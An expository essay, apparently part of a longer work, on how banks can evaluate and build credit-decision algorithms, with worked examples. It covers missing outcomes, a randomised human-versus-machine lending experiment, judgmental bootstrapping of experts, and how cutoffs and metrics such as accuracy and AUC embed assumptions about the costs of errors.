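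A bank that only wants to refuse more applicants is in a much better position. If applications reach its loan officers more or less at random, it can do what the researchers did with the lenient judges. It can take the loans its lenient officers made, remove the ones the model rates as riskiest, and see whether the rest did better than the loans its strict officers made. Because it made the loans it is removing, it would know both the losses it would have avoided by refusing them and the good business it would have given up.

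### When biased records teach the right lesson

Missing outcomes can also pass human prejudice on to an algorithm, even one that isn't designed to copy human decisions. If loan officers refused nearly every restaurant, the data would contain few restaurants that repaid. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows that whether an algorithm inherits the bias or can correct it depends on how inconsistent the human decisions were.

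His model is about hiring. Candidates come in two types, in equal numbers, and an employer tests only some of them. Type 1 candidates pass the test with probability *p*₁ and Type 0 candidates with a lower probability, *p*₀. The person who screens applications earns a reward *r* for each candidate who passes but also gets some satisfaction, *b*, from choosing Type 0. In addition, a random influence, *η*, pushes the screener towards or away from Type 1. It could come from the weather or last night's football, and it has nothing to do with the candidates. The screener chooses Type 1 when

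*rp*₁ + *η* > *rp*₀ + *b*

Let *q* be the probability of that. Cowgill considers screeners who are biased enough to choose the better type at most half the time.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on the records. For each candidate it learns from the type and from one outcome, which is 1 if the candidate took the test and passed, and 0 otherwise. Candidates who never got a test therefore count as failures. With enough data, the algorithm's predicted success rate is *qp*₁ for Type 1 and (1 − *q*)*p*₀ for Type 0. It always chooses the type with the higher prediction, so it chooses correctly only if

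*q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

Suppose that 60% of Type 1 candidates and 40% of Type 0 candidates would pass. The threshold is then 40%.

| How often the screener chooses Type 1 | Prediction for Type 1 | Prediction for Type 0 | Algorithm chooses | Pass rate, screener's choices | Pass rate, algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.40 | Type 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 30% of the time | 0.18 | 0.28 | Type 0 | 46% | 40% |
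| 45% of the time | 0.27 | 0.22 | Type 1 | 49% | 60% |

A biased but perfectly consistent screener produces an algorithm with the same bias. A slightly inconsistent one produces an algorithm that does worse than the screener, because it removes the lucky exceptions to the bias. Once the screener is inconsistent enough, the exceptions work like a crude experiment, and the algorithm learns from them which type is better. The larger the screener's mistake, the less inconsistency is needed to correct it. If 90% of Type 1 and 10% of Type 0 would pass, the threshold for inconsistency falls to 10%.

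The threshold exists because the algorithm counts untested candidates as failures, so how much of this carries over to a real lender depends on whether the lender does the same. An engineer who left them out, as Kleinberg and colleagues left out jailed defendants, would get predictions of 0.60 and 0.40 in both the second and third rows and choose correctly each time. Only the first row would remain unsolvable, because it contains no tested Type 1 candidates. A lender should therefore never record a refused applicant as a defaulter. If it avoids this and has a lot of data, it can learn from much less noise than Cowgill's threshold suggests.

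Leaving people out is safe in the model only because Cowgill also assumes that screeners have no private information. They make exceptions at random, so the Type 1 candidates they test are typical of Type 1. A loan officer who refuses most restaurants might instead make exceptions for owners who are impressive in person. Those restaurants will repay more often than the average restaurant would, so an algorithm trained on them will be too optimistic about the rest. The same records may well contain both random and deliberate exceptions.

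Noise in selecting people also can't fully correct for a biased outcome. Cowgill extends the model to cases where evaluators give Type 1's successes less credit than Type 0's. If this bias is large enough, no amount of noise in selection lets the algorithm overcome it. In commercial lending, renegotiation could bias the outcome in a similar way. If managers offer easier terms to firms they like and let the others default, the default records will match their preferences, and a model trained on defaults will learn those preferences.

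Cowgill shows in the model that algorithms correct the most bias where predictive models fit the historical data relatively badly. This is a problem for the bank whose managers a random forest could copy 95.9% of the time. Managers who decide so predictably are easy to replace with a copy, but their records contain few exceptions from which to learn whether another policy would work better. Any algorithm that replaces noisy people also ends the accidental experiments their inconsistency creates, so a bank that wants to keep learning has to run deliberate ones.

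### A lender lets chance decide

The car lender in *Rise of the Machines* did run a deliberate experiment, though its purpose was to compare people with a machine. The lender, one of the ten largest in its market in the United States, buys loans from dealerships. When a customer needs credit, the dealer asks several lenders to bid, and this lender's underwriter decides whether to bid and at what interest rate. From 2013, the lender gave each application to either a human underwriter or an automated system, with equal probability. In a presentation of the paper, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report that the lender assigned about 2 million applications this way, and that about 140,000 of them became loans.

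If a lender randomly assigns applications to people or a machine, it has much less need to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. A refusal brings the lender neither profit nor default in either case. As long as the people and the machine receive similar applications, the lender can compare the total profit from each one's decisions.

The machine's profit, as a share of the money invested, was 2.7 percentage points higher than the human underwriters' 26.4%, an advantage of 10.2%. Its default rate was 1.6 points lower, an advantage of 6.8%. These are averages per loan, but the machine made roughly half of the loans, so it didn't achieve them by making only a few excellent loans and earning less overall.

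Most of the loans had not reached the end of their term when the data stopped in 2019, so the researchers estimated the remaining payments with a default model trained on loans from before the experiment. The result doesn't seem to depend on these estimates. Among the 18,887 loans whose full term had ended, the machine's advantage was 2.5 points, almost the same as for all the loans.

The lender's "machine" was simpler than the word may suggest. The online appendix to *Rise of the Machines* describes an equation whose weights came from a regression that estimated the risk of default. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers and offered everyone in a tier the same interest rate. The equation was trained to predict default, and the researchers also judged the system by profit. It did well on both, but a higher profit doesn't show that the lender had found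 the most profitable rule, because the equation was not built to find one.

### How much of the profit was price?

The machine's interest rates averaged 0.44 percentage points above those of the human underwriters, on loans that cost borrowers about 19% a year. *Rise of the Machines* doesn't show how much of the extra profit came from higher rates and how much from better choice of borrowers, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit for the higher rates. On an $18,000 loan over six years, 0.44 points adds about $4.50 a month, or $330 in total if the borrower makes every payment. That is 1.8% of the amount lent, compared with a profit gap of 2.7%. The higher rates must have contributed less than 1.8%, since about a third of the borrowers repaid early and almost a quarter defaulted.

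When the researchers compared loans with similar borrowers, cars and terms, the difference in interest shrank to 0.29 points and the difference in profit only to 2.4. By the same calculation, price then accounts for at most half of the gap. Price is also a poor explanation for the lower default rate, because a higher monthly payment should make default more likely, if anything. (There is one indirect route. An underwriter who bids low will win more of the loans that other lenders considered risky, so cautious pricing may have spared the machine some bad borrowers.)

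The machine's advantage was largest for risky borrowers, with profit 5.31 points higher among those with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. The appendix only partly supports the abstract's claim that people did about as well on simple, low-risk loans. For borrowers with high credit scores and low debts, the machine still led by 2.64 points, about the same as its average lead. The smallest gap, 1.77 points, was for borrowers with medium scores and low debts.

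The researchers also measured complexity separately from risk, defining complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting whether a loan will default. The machine's lead grew with complexity even after they adjusted for the likelihood of default. They take this as a sign that people struggle to combine many facts at once.

Pay is another possible reason. The lender required a higher interest rate and special permission when high-risk borrowers wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters made a noticeably large number of loans just below that limit, where they could still bid competitively. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans there. Sasha Indarte, a Wharton economist who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference in 2021, noted that underwriters earned an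 average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. She suggested testing whether people would beat the machine at maximising their own pay.

If they would, the experiment is weaker evidence about human judgement than it appears. The underwriters may have judged the borrowers well but responded to a commission that rewarded them for winning business. The lender could then have recovered part of the 10.2% by changing the commission, without replacing the underwriters.

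### Who else was affected

The experiment measured what the lender wanted, and on that criterion its result is about as solid as evidence on this question gets. But the profit figure leaves out the effects on borrowers. The lender's extra $4.50 a month was a cost to them, though fewer of them defaulted and risked losing their cars. Whether they were better off overall depends on how much losing a car matters relative to many small payments, and on what happened to the applicants the machine rejected. Indarte pointed out that the data lack the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would also have helped to confirm that the assignment was random.

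The researchers checked whether the machine's advantage varied with the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealership's postal district, and found no significant differences. But that share describes the dealership's neighbourhood, not the borrower, so a lender could treat customers in the same district very unequally without affecting the result.

The lender's gain might also shrink if its competitors bought similar systems, as Indarte observed, because lenders that price risk equally well would have to undercut each other. Some of the profit would then go to borrowers as lower interest rates. An experiment at a single lender can't measure this.

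It is also unclear whether the result would hold for business loans. Indarte asked whether algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, such as in small-business lending. She also suspected that people with car loans are unusually likely to keep up their payments at high interest rates, because they need their cars to get to work.

A commercial bank could run the same experiment, but it would need far more loans. Nearly a quarter of the car borrowers defaulted, whereas fewer than 1% of the ratings in Harding and Vasconcelos's data were followed by a default. The bank would need about 340,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.8% reduction in a default rate that low, at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 680,000 loans is 18 times the number of ratings that the managers in that data gave in nine years.

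## Recovering the judgement behind the decisions

Few banks could run an experiment on 680,000 loans. But a bank that can't judge its managers by outcomes could still try to build an algorithm that copies what they know and leaves out their lapses. A manager who rates a firm 8 on Monday morning might have rated it 9 on Friday afternoon, and the bank wouldn't want the algorithm to reproduce that difference.

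In the 1960s, psychologists were already attempting this by fitting a formula to a person's past judgements and then using the formula in that person's place. The formula is a model of the judge, meaning anyone who makes judgements. Psychologists call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping. Building the model requires no data on outcomes. Although the model is built to copy the person, it often does slightly better than the person.

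### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, on an 11-step scale, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted the ratings from the scores. The result was a formula with 11 weights, one per score, that could rate any patient.

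Goldberg then compared the psychologists' and formulas' ratings with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' ratings 0.31 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the psychologist they copied. When he built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

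The gain is small, but it required no information about who was actually psychotic. It is also surprising, because psychologists believed the pattern across the scores mattered in ways no weighted sum could capture. Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so, unlike a formula, they give different answers to the same case.

Averaging several people's ratings also removes inconsistency, and here it worked better. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

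### Where the gain comes from

An equation from 1964 shows when a copy will beat the original. It belongs to the lens model, a framework that compares how recorded facts relate to a person's judgements with how they relate to the truth. A researcher runs two regressions on the same facts, one to predict the judgements and one to predict the outcomes. The person's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgements and outcomes, is then

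accuracy = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The table defines the terms and gives their values in Goldberg's study. A linear formula is a weighted sum of the facts.

| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | Correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | Correlation between the judgements and the best linear formula for predicting them | 0.77 | 0.89 |
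| *G* | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two formulas miss | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | Correlation between judgements and outcomes | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| *G*·*R*ₑ | Accuracy of the model of the judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The equation follows from splitting each judgement and each outcome into a part that regression predicts from the recorded facts and a remainder. If judgements and outcomes are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₛ²) and √(1 − *R*ₑ²). Regression leaves remainders uncorrelated with the recorded facts, so neither remainder is correlated with either predicted part. Accuracy is therefore the sum of two covariances, one between the predicted parts and one between the remainders.

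A model of the judge keeps only the predicted part of the judgement. Dropping the remainder eliminates the term containing *C* and the factor *R*ₛ, leaving *G*·*R*ₑ. *R*ₛ disappears because the remainder no longer dilutes the model's ratings and a correlation doesn't depend on scale.

A manager with *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.8 and *R*ₛ = 0.75 who departs from the formula for no good reason (*C* = 0) has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, while the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If private information explained enough of the departures to make *C* = 0.5, the manager's accuracy would rise by 0.20 to 0.74, and the manager would beat the model. The two would tie if *C* were about 0.45. Copying therefore improves accuracy unless the model drops enough private information to outweigh the benefit of removing noise.

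The copy and the person tie at a much lower value of *C* when the recorded facts predict the outcome badly or the person is already consistent. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the tie was at about 0.13 and the actual *C* was 0.08, so the copy was more accurate. The averaged ratings were more accurate than their copy because their actual *C* was 0.13, above the tie at about 0.09.

Goldberg proposes the method for situations where nobody has data on outcomes, but calculating *C* requires such data. So a bank that uses the method has to assume that its managers' departures from the formula are mostly noise.

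The bank could check part of this assumption by slipping old files into the managers' work and having them rate the same firms again. If a manager departs from the formula by two notches both times, the departure is probably not noise. The manager either knows something or has a fixed quirk, and the bank could tell which only from outcomes. If the second rating falls back to the formula's, the bank loses little by ignoring the departure.

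### Loan officers and bankruptcy

A 1976 study of bank lending by Robert Libby seemed to contradict Goldberg. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls it the only published exception he knew of. Libby gave 43 loan officers from small and large banks five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. 77% of the officers beat their own models, and Libby suggested that they might be too skilled for the models to improve on.

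Goldberg reanalysed the data the same year. Many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions, and the few firms with extreme values can distort a regression. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they modelled. At least some of the expertise that formulas had seemed unable to capture was a regular response to the ratios, which Libby's formulas had represented badly.

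The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied could easily make the same mistake. Their multinomial LASSO, which adds up weighted inputs, matched only about half of the managers' ratings, while their random forest matched 95.9%. If the forest's accuracy is genuine, nearly everything the simpler model misses follows a consistent pattern. A bank that switched to the simpler model to remove its managers' noise would mostly remove their policy. The forest would keep the policy, but there would be hardly any noise to remove, which leaves little room to improve on the managers. As Goldberg points out, the difference between a person and a model shrinks to nothing as *R*ₛ approaches 1.

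Beating the loan officers was also not much of an achievement. Dawes notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of Libby's firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 officers did better. (A fairer test would try the ratio on a new set of firms.)

### How much expertise is in the copy?

If a model of the judge works because it captures the judge's expertise, its weights should predict better than weights chosen without expertise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by generating 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five tasks. They fixed only the direction of each fact's effect, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every fact equally. The table shows each method's correlation with the truth.

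| What people predicted | People | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois, predicted by other students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
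| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of people beat the people every time. But random weights did about as well as the models or better on every task except the ellipses, and equal weights always did better. The admissions row comes from a study Dawes published in 1971, and its figure for the committee is based on only 23 students.

Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each one is a good or bad sign, but bad at combining them. A bank could obtain that expertise by asking its managers for a list, without fitting a model to their decisions. Adding up the facts also works only if each one is always a good sign or always a bad one. More debt may nearly always be worse for a lender, but fast growth might be reassuring in one firm and alarming in another, and a simple sum can't represent that.

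### Do experts gain anything?

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled results from 259 tasks in lens model studies. On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of those judgements had a correlation of 0.64. But about four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, in which people often had no information that the models lacked.

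*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people got feedback on their accuracy, since people at work seldom get it. Models did better than people in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may not have improved on experts' judgement.

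The lens model equation suggests why. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, *C* averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, presumably because experts use information that the researchers didn't record, or use the recorded facts in ways that a weighted sum misses. Putting the average values for each group into the equation gives a gain of about 0.13 for novices and 0.02 for experts, very close to what Kaufmann and Wittmann found. (The two analyses share some studies, and multiplying averages is only a rough guide.)

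Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected a smaller set of tasks for measurement error and similar problems. The average gain then rose to 0.23, and experts gained slightly more than novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann can't explain this reversal. The studies of lenders point to modest gains, with or without such corrections. Goldberg's reanalysis of Libby's data found a gain of 0.03, and a study of three experienced loan officers found gains of 0.09 for large firms and 0.02 for small ones.

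Camerer (1981) argued in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the method improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people without outcome data can apply it blindly. A slight improvement seems right on average, but applying the method blindly is riskier for a commercial bank. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models gained less over experienced people, and less when people had to find and interpret the facts themselves, as a bank manager does when assessing the quality of a firm's management. A better reason for the bank to model its managers may be Goldberg's argument that if the model is about as accurate as the experts, they can spend their time on something else.

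### A copy of New York's bail judges

The bail study tested the same idea on far more cases. Kleinberg and colleagues trained one model to predict which defendants would miss court and another to predict whether judges would release a defendant, given the facts on record. This second model, the "predicted judge", was not trained on who later missed court, and it had no data on what judges see for themselves, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If judges made good use of what they saw, the predicted judge should have done worse than they did.

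The researchers used contraction again, this time counting released defendants as jailed in order of how likely judges were to jail them, starting with the most likely. The table compares the results with those of a stricter group of judges and those of the model of defendants' risk.

| Who picks the extra people to jail | Extra share jailed to cut missed court dates by 9.9% | Cut in missed court dates from jailing an extra 6.6% |
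|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| The model of the judges | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| The model of defendants' risk | 2.8% | 20.1% |

The copy did better than the judges, even though it had no data on who missed court. It achieved half of the risk model's reduction in detentions and about a third of its extra reduction in missed court dates.

A model trained on many judges benefits both from being consistent and from averaging out the judges' individual quirks. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained models on single judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also did better than the judges. This test is less direct than Goldberg's, because the researchers compared the models with groups of stricter judges, not with the judge each model had copied.

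Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges depart from the model because of noise, not useful private information. Their result shows only that the noise outweighs the information. A judge could learn something from a defendant's manner and still make worse decisions overall by overreacting to it.

Lenders' use of soft information may be similarly uneven. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of credit union lending, found that using it led to worse loans when loan officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. The same officers may use it well at other times. A model that ignores soft information would avoid those worse loans, but it would also lose any benefit from the information when officers use it well.

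### Errors that averaging keeps

A model of the judge removes errors that vary from case to case but keeps those that people make consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, the model will weight it wrongly too. If all of a bank's managers are too hard on restaurants, a regression fitted to their decisions will penalise restaurants more reliably than any manager did.

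In the bail study, the copy of the judges used the same recorded facts as the risk model but performed much worse. Unless the judges had other goals, the shortfall must come mainly from how they habitually weighed those facts, because the copy had already removed most of the noise in their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues found, for instance, that the judges gave too little weight to defendants' criminal records.

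Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe a more general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. Programmers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they really want to know about a mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's opinion. The paper calls working back from the behaviour to the mental state "inversion", and compares it to sonar. A programmer needs psychology to infer a person's opinion from their decision, just as a submarine's crew needs physics to work out a distance from the time a sound takes to return.

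Their example is software that reads X-rays. Developers seldom know for certain what was wrong with each patient, so they train the software on what radiologists said. (Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion.) But what radiologists say about an X-ray can differ from their expert opinion of it. Their errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. After several healthy patients in a row, a radiologist may also feel that a sick one is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical algorithm that accounted for fatigue, and they say that developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

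Whether a model averages such lapses away depends on their direction. In an invented example, fresh radiologists report a certain kind of faint tumour 60% of the time, tired ones report it 30% of the time, and each group reads half of the scans. The records will then show a tumour in 45% of these cases. Software that gives the most common answer will report no tumour every time, although a fresh radiologist would usually have reported one. More scans wouldn't help, because the recorded rate would stay at about 45%.

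In this case the developers could record the hour of each reading and train the software to predict what a radiologist would say at the start of a shift. This method corrects only for influences that somebody thought to record, and it assumes that radiologists make their best judgements at the start of a shift.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest gathering more careful judgements on a small sample and using them to learn how everyday behaviour differs from what people really think. A bank could ask five managers to spend a full day on each of 200 files, compare their average ratings with those given in everyday work, and adjust its model for the difference. Goldberg's result with averaged ratings suggests that the panel would be more accurate than a typical manager.

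In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique for solving inversion problems. Part of the reason is that psychological theories usually predict only the direction of an error, but a programmer also needs to know its size to correct it.

It is easier to see where human decisions go wrong when there is an agreed standard to compare them with, as there is in baseball but not in lending. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval, and a machine trained on their calls would learn the oval.

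### What people would decide on reflection

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose considered judgement as the standard. The right decision, on this view, is the one that people would make if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, fully understood the situation and thought it through. The name "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgement. They write *D*(*X*) for the decision that a person actually makes in circumstances *X*, and *D*\*(*X*) for the considered one. The person's error is then

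ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

If a manager rates a firm 9 but would have rated it 7 on reflection, the error is 2.

This standard differs from the outcome criterion because a good decision can turn out badly. Approving a loan was a good decision if everything the bank could have known supported it, even if a flood later ruined the borrower.

Ludwig and colleagues sort familiar approaches by what each assumes about ε. Leaving people to choose for themselves assumes ε is close to zero. A nudge, such as enrolling workers in a retirement plan unless they opt out, assumes most people err in the same direction. A system that recommends what similar people chose assumes errors average to zero among people and choices with the same recorded features.

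Both ways of copying managers depend on an assumption about the managers' errors. Judging an algorithm by its agreement with managers assumes that their errors are negligible. Replacing the managers with a model of them assumes that the errors average out, which would be false for the managers who all judged restaurants too harshly and for the tired radiologists.

### Can anyone measure it?

Nobody can observe *D*\*, so Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether decisions are stable. An organisation would take a small random sample of people and give them further information, other suggestions or a different presentation of the same choice. If they stick to their decisions, those may be the decisions they would make on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and it can go wrong in both directions. A stubborn manager who turns down every restaurant, whatever anyone says,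 would pass. Decisions about a borderline applicant might change each time without any of them being a mistake.

New information also complicates the test. A manager who changes a rating after seeing a firm's latest orders may have made a mistake the first time, or may have made the best decision possible without them. The first rating was a mistake if the manager could feasibly have seen the orders earlier, and somebody has to decide how much research is feasible.

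The test can show that something is wrong without showing which answer is right. Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which students imagined running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor then brought out a better and cheaper one, but 85% of the students said they would still spend the last million. When the researchers offered the same choice without mentioning the earlier spending, most students said they wouldn't. The different answers show that many students hadn't reached a considered judgement. But we can only conclude that stopping is right if we accept the principle that money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, and that principle doesn't come from the test.

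Measuring considered judgement therefore takes some assumptions, but they can be much weaker than assuming the answer. To test its managers, a bank would have to assume that a rating shouldn't depend on the time of day, the order of the pages or the previous file, but not what the right rating is. Hardly anyone would object to those assumptions, and the bank could find a good deal of noise with them alone.

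They won't settle the harder cases. People disagree, even after careful thought, about whether a bank should care that a firm is minority-owned, and a manager's answer could be stable whether it is yes or no.

### Deciding for someone else

Most of the examples that Ludwig and colleagues develop are about people choosing for themselves. In an early version of a retirement savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, workers met a financial consultant to discuss how much to save. Of them, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% did neither. Nobody has to say which choice was right, because the workers had different needs and wishes. Considered judgement is attractive here because it allows for both these differences and people's mistakes.

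Ludwig and colleagues also apply the idea to judges and doctors, who decide for others. The allowance for individual differences is much harder to defend in these cases. Two savers with the same income can reasonably make different choices, but if two bank managers think equally carefully and still rate the same firm differently, the firm's chance of a loan depends on which manager gets its file. By the definition above, neither manager has made an error, but the bank would still want to remove the difference, and presumably the firm would too.

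It is also unclear whose interests the manager should consider. The human underwriters in the car-lending experiment earned a commission on each contract, so careful thought about their own interests might have led them to approve more loans. A bank presumably wants the decision its managers would reach after careful thought about the bank's interests, but then somebody has to tell them what those interests are. Borrowers thinking carefully about their own interests would reach different conclusions, which are ignored unless the bank or a regulator decides to consider them.

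The problem is smallest when the job is narrow, as it is for New York's bail judges and for managers who only rate a firm's risk. A considered judgement is then an opinion about a fact, such as how likely the firm is to default, so the manager's own wishes shouldn't affect it and later events can provide some check on it. The problem is larger when the manager decides whether to make the loan, because the bank may have conflicting aims. A manager can think carefully about a loan to a risky minority-owned firm and still not know how much profit the bank is willing to give up to make it.

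## How the loss function decides what counts as a good decision

Before an algorithm can approve loans, someone has to decide how bad a default is compared with turning away a good customer. If the bank never discusses this, a programmer makes the choice by picking a standard loss function or leaving the software's usual cutoff of 50% in place.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Suppose that a loan earns the bank *a* if the firm repays and costs it *b* if the firm defaults, and that the chance of default is *p*. The bank's expected profit is

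(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

A refusal earns nothing, so the bank should approve the loan when this figure is above zero. That happens when *a* is greater than *p*(*a* + *b*), or

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In the six-firm example, *b* was 5,000. The cutoff is therefore 1,500 / 6,500, or 23.1%, for a loan that would earn 1,500, and 300 / 5,300, or 5.7%, for one that would earn 300. A firm with a 10% chance of default is worth lending to in the first case but not in the second.

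This assumes that the bank can fund every loan worth making. If it can make only three, a new loan also has to beat the weakest one on the list. That was firm C's, with an expected profit of 700, so a loan that would earn 1,500 needs a risk below (1,500 − 700) / 6,500, or 12.3%. (This is why firm F would have made the list at a risk of 12% but not at 20%.)

The formula can also be used in reverse, since a cutoff of *p* implies that a default costs (1 − *p*) / *p* times as much as a repaid loan earns. A credit officer who refuses every firm with a default risk above 1% is treating one default as equivalent to losing 99 good customers, perhaps without realizing it.

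The 5,000 covers only the bank's own losses. If the bank also counted 2,000 for the harm a default does to the firm's owners, the cutoff for the loan earning 1,500 would fall from 23.1% to 17.6%. Lieli and White (2010), in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, derive the same kind of rule and note that a lender can also put a value on approving particular groups and so accept more risk from them.

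### What accuracy assumes

A lending model's accuracy is the share of its decisions that turn out right, counting both approved borrowers who repay and refused ones who would have defaulted. It treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, which sets *a* equal to *b* and puts the cutoff at 50%. A bank using that cutoff would lend to a firm with a 45% chance of default. If the bank gains 1,500 when the firm repays and loses 5,000 when it defaults, it should expect to lose 1,425 on that loan.

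Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accuracy is itself a welfare criterion, under which everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction and nothing else matters. That may suit a weather app, whose users all want the right forecast. In lending, it treats an applicant whom the bank rightly refuses as no worse off than one who gets a loan and repays it.

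Accuracy is especially misleading when defaults are rare. If 1% of firms default, a bank that approves everybody is 99% accurate. Suppose a model screens 10,000 firms, catches 50 of the 100 that would default, and wrongly refuses 198 of the 9,900 that would repay. It makes 248 errors, so it is only 97.5% accurate. If each default loses the bank 5,000 and each good loan earns 300, the model saves 250,000 in losses and costs 59,400 in lost business, so the bank should use it. If each good loan earns 1,500, the lost business comes to 297,000 and the bank should not. Approving everybody is more accurate in both cases because accuracy doesn't take these amounts into account.

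### Ranking borrowers or making money

Banks often avoid the problem of choosing a cutoff by judging a model on how well it ranks borrowers. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), banks and regulators prioritize ranking because a borrower's rank determines their rating class, and so the interest and fees they pay.

The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows, for every cutoff, the share of defaulters the model correctly flags and the share of repaying borrowers it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repaying borrower. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and the New York bail model scored about 0.71.

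AUC depends only on how a model ranks the firms. If a model estimated every firm's risk at half its true value, its AUC would be the same as if the estimates were correct, but a bank with a cutoff of 23.1% would approve firms with a true risk of 40%.

AUC can also favour a model that ranks well in the wrong part of the list. In *One Curve, Different Weights*, Baranovski (2026) constructs an example with ten applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and Model B 0.72. The table also shows the profit if each repaid loan earns 1,500 and each default costs 5,000.

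| Loans the lender can fund | Model A's choices | Profit | Model B's choices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 repay, 1 defaults | −2,000 | 3 repay | 4,500 |
| 5 | 4 repay, 1 defaults | 1,000 | 3 repay, 2 default | −5,500 |

A lender with money for three loans should choose Model B despite its lower AUC. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks most of the defaulters at the bottom of the list, which makes no difference to a lender that funds only the top three applicants. A lender that has to make five loans should choose Model A.

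Baranovski shows that AUC is based on a model's average performance over every number of loans the lender could make, with equal weight on each. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that use models to rank borrowers who are behind on their payments. In its example, one model has an AUC of 0.80 and another 0.70, yet two types of issuer would be right to choose different models. A company that knows how much money it has should test models at that level of funding.

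The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a default and 0 for a repayment). It penalises the model that halves every risk. But Baranovski shows that, for a model with correct probabilities, the score gives equal weight to every cutoff from 0% to 100%. The cutoffs for the six firms all lie between 5.7% and 23.1%, so more than 80% of the weight falls on cutoffs that this bank would never use.

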